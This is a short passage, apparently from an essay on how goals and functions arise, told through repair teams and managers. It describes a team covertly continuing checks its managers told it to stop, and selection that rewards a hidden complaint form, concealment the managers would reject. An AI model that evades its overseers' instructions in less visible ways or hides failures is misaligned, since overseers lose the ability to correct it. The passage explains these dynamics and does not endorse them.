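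A disagreement between the managers and the teams would help show what goal, if any, a team has. Suppose the managers now want cheap repairs and tell the teams to stop double-checking. A team that stops immediately may have had the goal of doing what the managers ask. A team that continues as before may only have a habit. If a team looks for a less visible way to keep checking, there is good reason to say that reducing faults has become its own goal.

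A habit can also have a function that serves nobody's goal. Suppose the managers want satisfied customers but copy the teams with the fewest complaints, and a careless edit has made one team's complaint form hard to find. As the company copies that team, the hidden form acquires the function of keeping complaints down. The managers would be appalled if they knew, and the agents may not know that the form exists.
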